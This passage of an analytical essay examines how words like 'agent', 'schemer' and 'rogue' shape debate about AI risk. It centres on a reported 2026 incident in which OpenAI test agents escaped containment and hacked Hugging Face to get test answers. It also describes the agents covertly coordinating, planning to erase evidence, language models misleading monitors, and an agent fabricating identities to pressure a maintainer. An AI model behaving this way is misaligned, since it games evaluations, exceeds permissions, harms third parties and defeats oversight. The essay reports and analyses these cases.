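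Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle, of the University of Warwick, would object to the table because it treats agency as something a machine either has or lacks. *Agents without Agency*, their 2025 conference paper, argues that people attribute agency to one another and to things, and that the attribution can vary with the observer and the situation. The paper draws on anthropologists who study languages such as Samoan, where grammar can give clues to whom or what a speaker regards as an agent.

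Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, for example, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. Five of the six treat agency purely as a property of an individual and leave out accountability, by which Timaite and Castelle mean that others can praise or blame the agent, grant it rights and expect it to perform duties. They think agency makes no sense without accountability. To find out whether a piece of software is an agent, they would ask its users whether they blame it when it fails, consider it answerable for what it did, and would give it a present and expect one back.

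This shows that AI researchers and social scientists use "agent" very differently. The researchers' sense is incoherent, as Timaite and Castelle conclude, only if one already accepts that accountability is essential to agency. Much of the dispute disappears under Chalmers's method. If neither side may use the word "agent", both can agree that a coding program can change a company's files without asking, and that people don't treat it as a person.

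Their prediction shows the same difference. They all but guaranteed that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", because questions about blame and presents sounded absurd. They may have been right in their own sense of "agent". But by July 2026, Chai and Railton described coding agents as commercially mature, with deployment under way in software engineering, research and business. Customers evidently did not require accountability in the anthropological sense before adopting them.

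One practical worry remains after the change of vocabulary. Timaite and Castelle fear "agency washing", in which a company escapes liability by treating its product as the one that acted. The worst cases would require courts to recognize software as a legal person, which Timaite and Castelle think is unlikely to happen soon. They also cite experimental research suggesting that when a robot hurts somebody, people tend to look for a human to blame. If that holds generally, a company that blames its AI agent may not convince the public.

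### Evidence for one sense, conclusions about another

An argument equivocates when a key word changes meaning between steps, and this is easy to miss with "agent" and "goal". For example, someone might observe that a chess program is easiest to predict if we suppose that it wants to win, infer that it has a goal, and conclude that it will resist being unplugged mid-game. The observation supports "goal" in the second sense on the list, but the conclusion requires at least the third. It also requires a program that can represent its electricity supply, which isn't part of the chess position the program analyses.

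Timaite and Castelle accuse researchers who study deception by AI of a similar mistake. In some experiments, the researchers tell a language model that it wants to achieve a goal that requires deception, and then report that it deceives. Timaite and Castelle argue that these researchers assume the kind of agency they claim to discover. The objection is fair if someone concludes from such a test that the model has deceitful wishes of its own, but weaker if they conclude only that the model *can* deceive when given a reason. That ability could matter to a company that plans to give the model a sales target.

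Even careful writers can slip between senses of "agent". Chai and Railton count a vacuum cleaner as an agent, but late in their paper they write that AI agents in general will share with human agents "a fundamental concern" with having the freedom, security and resources to pursue their goals. A vacuum cleaner does not seem to have any concern for freedom. They presumably mean agents with much higher profiles, and they add that the full answer depends on each system's reward function. But a reader who remembers only the earlier, broader sense of "agent" will apply the claim to many systems for which it is false.

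People make the opposite mistake too. They point out, probably correctly, that a machine has no conscious intentions, and infer that it can't carry out a harmful plan.

### Grace's argument about "goal-directedness"

The most careful version of the charge against the worriers comes from somebody who takes their argument seriously. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the holes she sees in the usual case for existential risk from AI. Katja Grace published it through AI Impacts, a project that collects arguments and evidence about the future of AI. She states the case in three premises:

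1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems would be capable of taking control of it from humans.

People usually give three reasons for the first premise. Goal-directed systems are useful, so companies will pay for them. Training may produce such systems even when nobody intends it. And "coherence arguments" suggest that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them more consistent, and that a slightly goal-directed system will therefore become more goal-directed.

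The second premise depends on a very strong kind of goal-directedness, which economists and philosophers call utility maximization. A maximizer always does whatever best promotes one fixed ranking of outcomes, given what it believes. For many such rankings, it can use almost anything that gives it leverage, including other people's resources. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they are probably rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

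Grace objects that the reasons for the first premise may support only a weaker kind of goal-directedness. She describes a spectrum that begins with a thermostat. A thermostat that also controls the windows is further along. A system near the far end keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by rebuilding the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and founding a vast mining empire. No physical system reaches the end, because perfect maximization would take too much computation. She therefore calls everything on the spectrum that pushes towards a goal, including a human, a "pseudo-agent" at best.

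Some pseudo-agents could be useful and still quite weak. A household robot might consist of an enormous number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". With enough good rules it would tidy the house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy it, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent. An AI system that ran Walmart might make strategic plans and forecast sales, as a person in that job would, without trying to manipulate everybody's brains with nanotechnology.

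Grace thinks buyers may prefer something like this. If maximizers are as dangerous as the second premise says, a slightly wrong goal will cause an owner trouble long before it destroys the world, and the owner will buy something more predictable. She observes that employers would often rather have staff who follow the rules than staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She also doubts that coherence arguments settle much, because a creature with circular preferences among apples, oranges and pears might try to correct one of them and remain just as inconsistent.

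The gap is easier to see when the premises are stated without the word. The first is that AI systems will tend to bring about the results people ask for, and the second is that a system which seizes *every* effective opportunity to bring about a result will probably be disastrous. Both could be true without implying anything about the systems people actually build. Grace presents this as a gap that somebody may be able to fill, not as a proof that AI is safe.

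Events since 2022 have filled part of that gap. In one of her reassuring scenarios, the market mostly wanted systems like the early GPT models or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. But Chai and Railton cite a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99 percent were exploring or developing agents. Chai and Railton add, however, that people still set most of the goals of current agents, which choose only the sub-goals and plans. Such agents therefore sound closer to her imagined manager of Walmart than to the thermostat with a mining empire. There is now clearly demand for systems that plan, but that isn't evidence of demand for maximizers.

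### How much agency danger requires

Someone worried about AI risk can reply to Grace that catastrophe doesn't require a maximizer. Grace writes that humans may not be very far along her spectrum and are already enough like maximizers "to be alarming". People have wiped out many species without pursuing any consistent goal. Dennett said that a chess player who denies that the machine wants anything will still lose to it, and there is no obvious reason why a general who denied that an opposing machine had goals would do better.

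The reply is right about harm in general. The thinnest sense is enough there, because a faulty thermostat can burn down a house. The difficulty is Bob's warning, in which the developers can't stop the system in time. A fire caused by a thermostat doesn't adapt when the fire brigade arrives, but a system that defeated determined efforts to stop it would probably have to act effectively in situations its builders never tested, while people worked against it. The intentional stance alone can't establish that a system could do this. It may have predicted the system's behaviour well so far, but Dennett warned that such predictions fail wherever the design falls short of the ideal, and nobody can be sure in advance where that will be.

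So Bob needs the third sense, planning, and some reason to expect persistence. It is not enough for a supporter to show that it is convenient to talk about what a chatbot wants. Chai and Railton connect planning and persistence much as Russell did with the coffee robot, and add that an agent able to form its own sub-goals might also evade monitoring or quietly divert resources to itself. They cite language models that have already produced misleading information when people tried to monitor them.

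### "Schemer"

Researchers chose some of the field's terms for the thick associations that Bob doesn't need. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "schemer" for one kind of deceptive system. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained in an online discussion that he couldn't tell from the report whether most humans would count as schemers.

Another participant pointed Barnett to a definition of a schemer as an AI that tries to score well in training because a good score is a way of getting power, for itself or for other AIs. The participant compared it to an employee who pretends to be loyal to the company to win a promotion. Barnett replied that this didn't answer his question. An AI might occasionally say things it didn't believe, to avoid a penalty or keep some legitimate influence. Read strictly, the definition would make that AI a schemer, but people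 do much the same at work and at family dinners, often from kindness.

He then imagined a visitor from 2030 who reports that researchers have confirmed that AI agents are schemers by default. Most listeners would be alarmed. If the visitor explained that the AIs only told the sort of lies people tell to fit in, the listeners would feel misled by the word "schemers".

Barnett was too hard on the report if he meant that it didn't define "schemer". His better point is that the definition leaves unclear how much power the AI must seek and how often it must pretend. The term is vague in the way that "tall" is, which matters because Carlsmith also discusses how likely training is to produce a schemer. That probability is hard to interpret if "schemer" could mean anything from a flatterer to a conspirator, especially since the word suggests a conspirator.

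John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had defended words of this kind decades earlier. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he objects to the demand that anyone who speaks of a machine's beliefs must say how to tell, in every possible state of the world, whether the machine has them. He argues that such concepts have meaning only within approximate theories, and that the demand destroys them without good reason. This is a sensible defence of saying that a chess program "believes its king is safe". It is a weaker defence of estimating the probability that an AI is a "schemer", since one could simply say what the AI would do.

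### McDermott's warning

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers who gave parts of their programs names like GOAL and UNDERSTAND. A loop called UNDERSTAND runs exactly the same way if the programmer renames it G0034, so the name can't be evidence that the loop understands anything. By choosing it, the programmer has assumed what he was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott says that such a programmer may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (in a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces from a paper by Melanie Mitchell).

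His remedy was to use the meaningless name and then see whether anybody was still impressed. Some programs of the period recorded that happiness is a state of mind with a line like this:

IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)

To a human reader the line seems to contain a small piece of psychology. McDermott replaced one name:

IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)

This looks much less impressive, although the program works as before. In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky goes further and replaces all the suggestive English names with random symbols. This is much like applying his rule about taboo words to code.

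McDermott's warning applies to modern AI at a different stage. Nobody writes a part called GOAL into a language model, because training adjusts a huge quantity of unnamed numbers. Researchers supply the names afterwards, when they describe what the model did. Under McDermott's test, they would first report the behaviour under a label like G0034, then argue that it deserves to be called scheming. But renaming a part doesn't remove an ability, a limit of the test that sceptics sometimes forget. A program that can beat its programmer at chess can still do so after it is renamed G0034.

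### Who gains from "agentic AI"

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) think that McDermott's problem has become an industry practice. They start from polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, and call the practice they object to "glosslighting". Speakers give a familiar word a narrow technical meaning but let the public understand it in the familiar sense. If anyone complains, the speakers can say they meant the technical one.

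"Agent" is one of LaCroix and colleagues' main examples. In everyday and philosophical use, an agent deliberates, intends things and may bear moral responsibility. In technical use, it can be any program that turns inputs into outputs. LaCroix and colleagues describe an "agentic" system as a loop that generates text, reads its own output, calls on other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Google, by contrast, describes AI agents as having "reasoning, planning, and memory" and a degree of autonomy. Journalists then ask who is to blame when AI agents screw up, as *Wired* did in a May 2025 headline.

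LaCroix and colleagues document the pattern better for "reasoning" than for "agent". The researchers who introduced "chain of thought", a method of getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, left open in their paper whether the model was really reasoning, but the paper's title says that the method "elicits reasoning". People who read only the title will take the word in its everyday sense, while the caveat remains available as a reply to anyone who objects. For "agent", LaCroix and colleagues say that companies fall back on a minimal description when pressed, but they cite no instance of a company doing so.

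LaCroix and colleagues say that none of this has to show that firms *intend* to mislead. They use "strategic" for effects that speakers could foresee and that institutions reward, even if every speaker is sincere. Their introduction likewise covers exploitation of a word's flexibility that is "either deliberate or merely foreseeable". But they aren't consistent. In the next section they say that strategic polysemy occurs when a speaker does intend to communicate distinct senses, and later they write that the "end-goal" of both hype and panic is to generate hype in order to accumulate capital. In ordinary English a strategy is planned, so a casual reader of their title will expect evidence of a plan. If challenged, LaCroix and colleagues can point to their broader definition, which is uncomfortably close to what they accuse the industry of doing.

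LaCroix and colleagues offer definitions, headlines and an account of incentives. Evidence of intent would look different. It might be an internal email, a marketing test in which "agent" outsold "automated workflow", or a record of a company keeping the word after learning that its customers had misunderstood it.

The evidence of benefit is also indirect. LaCroix and colleagues cite marketing research by Stephanie Tully and colleagues (2025), who found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and suggested that companies might gain by targeting them. This gives companies a reason not to explain too much, but it doesn't show that the word "agent" makes anybody more receptive, or that sales would fall if Google used another word. As LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge, researchers in robotics and decision theory also used the word long before companies sold chatbots. Engineers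 may keep using it mainly because it is short.

Their strongest claim is that researchers are negligent, more than that they are plotting. They argue that researchers now know how the public understands these words, that plainer words exist, and that anyone who keeps using the current ones shows "wilful disregard". That is roughly recklessness on the legal scale from the debate about accidents. The charge is reasonable when a company is advertising to the general public, but weak when two engineers are discussing a control loop.

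LaCroix and colleagues offer researchers a translation table that replaces "agent" with "Model wrapped in a control loop with memory, tools, and a task-selection policy". Bob could adopt this wording and warn that such a model, if capable enough, might do enormous damage that its developers didn't want and couldn't stop. Alice would probably find the warning less frightening and much harder to remember, but she would have just as much reason to ask whether it was true.

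## Describing one event as accident, attack or rogue AI

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability got out of OpenAI's sealed-off test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees had not directed the models to do this and did not know about it for several days.

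Apart from the size of the damage, this event is what Bob warned Alice about. A very capable system did something its developer didn't want, and the developer noticed too late. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, calls the breach serious but says its immediate consequences were limited. Within six weeks, people who agreed about most of the facts had described the event as an accident, an attack, a case of rogue AI and the work of a civilization.

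### From "attacker" to "byproduct"

Hugging Face published first, on 16 July, before it knew where the intrusion had come from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an "autonomous AI agent system" but also referred to an "attacker" and an "adversary", and the company had gone to the police. It thought the agents might be running on a commercial model that somebody had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or on an open model without restrictions. Either way, a criminal would probably have been behind the software. Like Alice, Hugging Face seems to have assumed misuse.

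On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Hugging Face's log of the intrusion, with more than 17,000 events, had not changed, but the presumed criminal had turned out to be a company running a test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reported that he also found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". The two remarks are compatible because OpenAI's software could act in ways the company did not intend.

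OpenAI changed its wording too. In July it called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Its technical report described the models' actions as "unintended" and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a later OpenAI page, says the company first understood the event mainly as a security issue but now attributes it to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI thus reclassified the same break-in from a security issue to an alignment issue, and many published schemes put these in separate categories.

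Calling the event an "accident" clearly asserts only that it was unintended, which nobody seems to dispute. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have foreseen it. Its technical report also covers earlier episodes, in May and early July, when agents used internal software to communicate in unexpected ways and then compromised that software. If this was an accident, it looks more like the result of recklessness than of unforeseeable bad luck, although OpenAI did think it had contained the risk.

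The programmer Simon Willison uses both words in the title of *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). His meaning is clear because "accidental" describes OpenAI's side of the event and "cyberattack" describes what the models did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* has "OpenAI's cyberattack against Hugging Face", without "accidental". The column later explains that the models broke out of a test, but someone who read only that phrase could easily think that OpenAI had ordered the attack.

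### "Rogue"

Many journalists preferred "rogue". Perrigo wrote of "rogue OpenAI models". NPR's headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, attributes the idea to the company, but the word doesn't appear in any of the OpenAI statements that NPR quotes.

We sometimes call mindless things such as waves "rogue", but "going rogue" usually describes spies, soldiers and police officers who stop taking orders and follow their own plans. The phrase correctly implies that OpenAI had not authorized the break-in. It also suggests that the models decided to rebel, which is much more doubtful, since they seem to have been trying to do well on the test OpenAI had given them.

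"Rogue" also usually describes an exception in an otherwise obedient group. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) puts the number of agents involved at 1,200. With that many, it probably makes sense to examine how the agents were trained and instructed before considering their individual characters.

Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, dislikes the phrase for a different reason. Like "escape" and "hallucinate", it describes AI models as if they were people, whereas other products are said to malfunction. He thinks this is convenient for the companies, because people who believe that the software acts by itself will hold its makers less responsible. The social scientist Hannes Cools made the same complaint to NPR. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, and OpenAI had switched some off so that the test would show what the models could really do.

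The table sets out what a reader might reasonably infer from each wording alone. The writers often say more elsewhere.

| Wording | Did anyone intend it? | What caused it? | Who is to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Attacker", "adversary" (Hugging Face, 16 July) | Yes, somebody unknown | An autonomous agent system | Whoever was running it |
| "Unintended", "a byproduct" (OpenAI) | No | Models trying to solve a test | Nobody in particular |
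| "Accidental cyberattack" (Willison) | Not OpenAI | OpenAI's test | OpenAI, though not for malice |
| "OpenAI's cyberattack" (Platformer) | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| "Lost control" (Booth) | No | A failure to contain the models | OpenAI |
| "Rogue" (Perrigo) | Not OpenAI, perhaps the models | Disobedience | Mostly the models |
| "A human decision" (Cools, quoted by NPR) | No | Missing safeguards | OpenAI |

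### Did the models follow instructions?

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Cools also said that the AI "followed specific instructions", and OpenAI's prompt did call for "complex attack paths". But according to *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), the instructions made clear that the agents should use only the weakness the test assigned to them, and that they would fail otherwise. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, compared the agents to a student who breaks into the teacher's house for the answer key. Even if the exam were to pick the lock on a box, the student would not have permission to pick the lock on the teacher's house.

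Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, puts Cools's point more strongly. He wrote about the OpenAI case that agents "do what their code tells them to do", comparing them to water finding its way down a slope. He said of a different case, involving Anthropic's models, that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

"Tell" can mean to determine what happens or to ask for it. A program's code tells the computer what to do in the first sense, even when the program deletes your photographs by mistake, but that doesn't mean a person asked for that result. Seth's comparison with water is a good reminder that a process can reach a destination without wanting to. But water that meets a dam doesn't exchange messages with other water about how to get past it, and that difference matters to anyone responsible for the dam.

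One case in Ahmed's article fits Seth's description badly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that an agent running on an Anthropic model had invented online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute said this was the first time it had clearly seen such risks appear in the real world "without specific prompting".

### Patel's civilizations

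Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, published his account on 29 August after spending three days reading a 38-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page one by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. He wanted to tell the story in plain English. In his version, three "secret AI civilizations" rise and fall inside OpenAI over three months. He casts one agent as Philip of Macedon and its successor as Alexander the Great, and he describes the agents as "giddy with excitement" when they discover that they can leave each other messages.

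Patel had some evidence for his description. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages, and some sound very excited, such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Patel also points out that the agents called themselves a "collective" before he did. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that "civilization" was compelling because people could understand it. The models work in mathematics but write in English, so their messages looked like a conversation among people.

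Seth called the account "dangerously misleading", though he agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that OpenAI's tests needed much better containment. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) surveys the argument that followed. The technologist Sriram Krishnan recommended Patel's post for its timeline, but said that the agents were not civilizations and had no more desires than a thread in a computer's processor. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had already asked AI safety researchers to drop "loaded language" such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide". She was replying to Yudkowsky, who had written about agents "suiciding" for the benefit of the swarm.

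On the other side, Henry Shevlin, also a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism". An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that picturing "guys living in computers" would probably prepare people for the future better than the alternative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, understands the temptation to use human terms but insists that the technology is a tool.

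One commentator thought the argument reflected company culture, with Google's staff treating AI as a normal technology and Anthropic's treating it as something like a person. Hurley found that a person's employer was a very poor predictor of their view. Kasirzadeh and Shevlin, for example, disagreed despite working at the same company. Anthropic was a partial exception, where the researcher Andy Hall described a "hive mind" whose agents threw "their digital bodies against electric wires".

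### The Associated Press steps in

On 23 September, the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, posted a reminder that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It told journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics. Landymore (2026) collected some of the replies in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Shevlin pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and said that people routinely use mental language "without literal commitment". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that AIs clearly do think, and that any definition of "think" must be bad if it excludes a system able to solve Millennium Problems (a set of famous mathematics problems).

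Ball and the AP are probably using different senses of "think". Ball is right if thinking means working through a hard problem to a correct answer, but if it means having conscious thoughts, a proof doesn't show that the machine has any. The AP's four verbs also differ widely. "Feel" seems to require experience, while "want" has much less demanding senses that are useful for predicting what a chess program will do.

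The AP could have given the same instruction without making any claim about machine minds. Careful reporters already write that a politician *said* he was sorry, because they can't observe his remorse. Similarly, a reporter could write that OpenAI's agents sent each other excited-sounding messages, and leave open whether anything felt excitement.

*AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, a Columbia Journalism Review column by Anika Collier Navaroli, defends the guidance. Navaroli had lost count of the stories about AI "going rogue". She compares the Hugging Face agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after remembering from another holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. The child was quick to spot a pattern and had "a ton of motivation", but nobody would say that the child had escaped containment.

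This joke about headlines works against "rogue" and "superintelligence", which make an event sound grander than it was. It is an odd defence of the AP's rule, though, because children do think, want and understand. Navaroli explains what happened by mentioning how much this one wanted to play a game, so the comparison gives no reason to avoid "want". It also makes the event sound milder than it was, since a hotel guest is allowed to use the Wi-Fi. Her more practical advice, taken from the AP, is to report what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect.

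### Whether human terms overstate the evidence

Hurley separates three complaints about human terms. People often make them together, but they need different answers.

One problem with describing AI in human terms is that it implies more than anybody knows. In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, Costa (2026) argues that AI safety researchers project intentions, personas and even feelings onto models, and that this affects how they design their studies and interpret the results. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, human terms can also hide important limitations of the software. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, Davis worries that journalists who attribute motives and emotions to machines will exaggerate the threat.

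This applies to some of Patel's words more than others. His only evidence for "giddy" and "delighted" is the text the agents wrote, and a model that has learned from human writing will produce excited sentences whether or not it feels anything. "Conspiracy" has better support because, by Patel's account, the agents worked out how to cheat and then discussed how to erase the evidence and make their answers look legitimate. Someone can call that secret planning without taking a view on the agents' inner lives. "Civilization" seems to add only drama and a suggestion of conquest.

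In response to the general complaint, Shevlin argues that avoiding human terms has risks too. People who think of AI systems as mere tools will imagine them as "far more inert, passive, and dumb than they really are". Patel's account offers some support. In early July, OpenAI noticed that its agents had crashed an internal system, and it fixed the weakness they had been using. It did not realize that the agents had also been using the system to talk to each other. Someone who thought of the agents as clever people cheating together might have looked for messages between them.

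Goedecke (2026) argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that regarding AI as broadly human-like makes the agents' behaviour easier to predict. The agents cooperated, formed a hierarchy, sometimes refused to take part and sometimes sacrificed themselves for the group. He says that someone with this view could expect all of these behaviours, whereas someone who regards AI as just a program needs a new theory for each one. He compares anthropomorphizing AI to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which is useful even though no individual at Amazon may want it.

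The comparison with Amazon is good, but the argument about prediction is weaker than it looks. People sometimes cooperate and sometimes refuse, so a theory that predicts only human-like behaviour would have fitted either result. Training offers a more specific explanation. Patel reports that OpenAI had been training the model to work with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible, and some of its tasks really were impossible. According to Axios, the economist Christian Catalini, one of Patel's critics, thought the human terms hid the role of training. He said that there was "no evil intent" and that the agents were solving the sort of problem their makers had drilled them on. The training explanation predicts persistence and cooperation without reference to human nature, and it identifies what OpenAI should change.

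Shevlin is right that people need to expect resourceful behaviour, but they can do so without believing that software feels giddy. Google DeepMind's safety plan already treats a misaligned model as an adversary when planning defences. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his research, told Axios that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without human terms. The critics' own wording supports him. Cools says the AI "followed" instructions, and even OpenAI's carefully worded technical report describes models "attempting" to do something.

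### Whether human terms shift the blame

The second complaint is about accountability. Hurley quotes Matthew Kenney as saying that human terms move the blame from the company to "some abstract entity", when the important fact is that OpenAI built a system that hacked Hugging Face. Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California calls the general problem "accountability laundering". Ahmed quotes her describing a shell game in which the designer, the company that deploys the system, the business customer and the user can each say that nobody yet knows who is responsible.

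Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), published two months before the incident, gives the fullest version of the argument and is mainly about laws. A statute that says an AI "makes a decision" blurs the difference between software that produces a score and an official who acts on it. It also leaves out the people who chose the data, the objective and the threshold. Brookings proposes using verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank" for systems, and keeping "decide" for people and institutions. A law should specify which contractor runs the face-matching software, who trained it and what threshold it uses, rather than say that AI verifies identity.

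This argument is persuasive for statutes, because a court has to know whom to hold liable. It also applies to purchasing, since an official who orders a system that can "see an apple" has not specified the lighting or how many mistakes are acceptable.

The argument is less convincing for ordinary descriptions of an event. People still blame a dog's owner when the neighbours say that the dog wanted to bite the postman. Shea-Blymyer's comparison uses many human terms, even saying that the agent "thought to itself", but it begins with someone who tells a student to do bad things, locks the room and leaves for the weekend. Most listeners would blame that person. Patel, whom the critics consider the worst offender, still writes that AI training is "kinda sloppy", that OpenAI accidentally gave its models impossible tasks, and that it "seems to have gotten lazy" about checking for cheats.

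Language that avoids human terms for machines can hide responsibility just as well. OpenAI's technical report says the tests ran "with certain safeguards disabled", a phrase that doesn't mention who disabled them. Cools's sentence is better on this point because it refers to a human decision. To assign blame, readers need a list of the choices OpenAI made, and a writer can supply or omit that list in either vocabulary. Whether readers of "rogue" blame companies less is a question for experiments, which the next section covers.

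### Whether human terms invite concern for machines

The third complaint is that such language encourages the public to give AI systems a moral standing they haven't earned. Patel's opening might have this effect, because he says that civilizations "got wiped out", which sounds like a massacre. The first civilization ended when OpenAI repaired a security hole and unknowingly deleted the agents' message board. A reader who mourns for that has probably misunderstood what OpenAI did. If such sympathy made engineers slower to switch off a dangerous system, it could do serious harm.

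One reply is that refusing to describe AI in human terms is also dangerous. Goedecke argues that it is morally sensible to avoid the habit of treating human-like things as mere tools. Anthropic has a model welfare programme, and Hurley reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said nobody knows whether the models are conscious. If some future system could suffer, a rule against saying so would make the suffering harder to report.

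Neither "wiped out" nor the AP's statement is evidence about whether an AI can die. For the Hugging Face incident, a writer can easily avoid the problem by saying what was deleted. Yudkowsky's "suiciding" could become "took steps that ended their own runs to help the other agents". That wording gives someone who cares about AI welfare the same facts to argue from, and it keeps the part that is alarming to a security engineer, which is that some agents put the group's success ahead of their own.

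### One sentence rewritten

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie give rules for people who want to avoid human terms altogether. They recommend describing a system by its function, giving the active role to the people who build or use it, and avoiding metaphors about thinking. They also suggest replacing "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", "goal" with "success condition", and "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". They offer no substitutes for emotional words because they think these systems have no emotions to describe.

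Here is a sentence made from typical headline language:

> Rogue AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

Under Bender and Inie's rules, it might become:

> OpenAI tested probabilistic, unverified software manipulators with some safeguards switched off. Their output breached the systems of Hugging Face, a likely source of data that would meet the test's success condition.

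The new sentence is twice as long. Bender and Inie admit that their versions can be clunky, but they think slowing down may do people good. The new sentence makes OpenAI the subject, mentions the missing safeguards, and is less likely to make readers picture a robot physically escaping. It also adds the useful word "unverified", which had no equivalent in the headline.

But some of the substitutes have their own connotations. "Probabilistic" accurately describes how the models produce text, but it may suggest that the outcome was due to chance, when the agents took thousands of actions that led to one outcome. "Manipulator" means a devious person in everyday English.

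The rule about people causes more trouble. Bender and Inie change "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT", which is an improvement because the students did use it. The same change here would give "OpenAI used software to breach Hugging Face", and readers would think OpenAI had done it on purpose, as Alice did at first. The rule works well when a person directs the software, but the main news in July was that nobody had directed it.

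The rewritten sentence also loses the purpose of the break-in. It says that Hugging Face was a likely source of the right data, and leaves the reader to guess what this had to do with the breach. A version that takes the best of both would be about the same length:

> OpenAI tested AI models with some safeguards switched off and failed to contain them. Without anyone telling them to, the models broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

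Readers need the words "to get" to understand why the models went to Hugging Face and not to a bank. Bender and Inie might still object that the words seem to give software a purpose, but they don't have to mean any more than they do when we say a chess program gives up a pawn to get a better position.

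## What experiments show about the effect of wording

Krueger thinks the word "accident" excuses AI developers from blame, and Coutu said road-safety workers were abandoning it for a similar reason. Nobody seems to have tested how the word affects readers of stories about AI. Researchers have tested it in stories about car crashes, but they usually changed several other things at the same time.

### Two experiments on crash reports

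In *Language Matters*, von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025) gave each of 1,537 people in Germany one of three versions of an invented news story about a driver who kills a pedestrian. The sample matched the German population in age, gender, income and region.

The first version copied the usual style of German newspapers. It called the event an *Unfall* (accident), used the headline "Pedestrian hit by car – dead", and included a common German construction in which the victim "got himself severe injuries". The second version had *Kollision* in the headline and made the driver the subject of the main sentences. The third kept those changes and added that drivers often broke the speed limit on this street, that it had no pedestrian crossing, and that five pedestrians had already died in the city that year. It also left out a statement that the driver had "overlooked" the man.

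Readers then divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the driver, the pedestrian and anything else. They also chose penalties for the driver and rated ways to make the street safer.

| | Usual style | Driver as subject | Driver as subject, with added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's share of responsibility | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian's share | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Other causes | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
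| Readers who wanted no penalty | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Readers who would take away the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Readers who supported redesigning the street | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

Rewording the story shifted four to five percentage points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver. Because individual answers varied so much, this is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually count as a small effect. The third version had a larger effect, but much of that was probably a response to information rather than to wording. Someone who learns that drivers speed on a street with no crossing has good reason to blame the pedestrian less.

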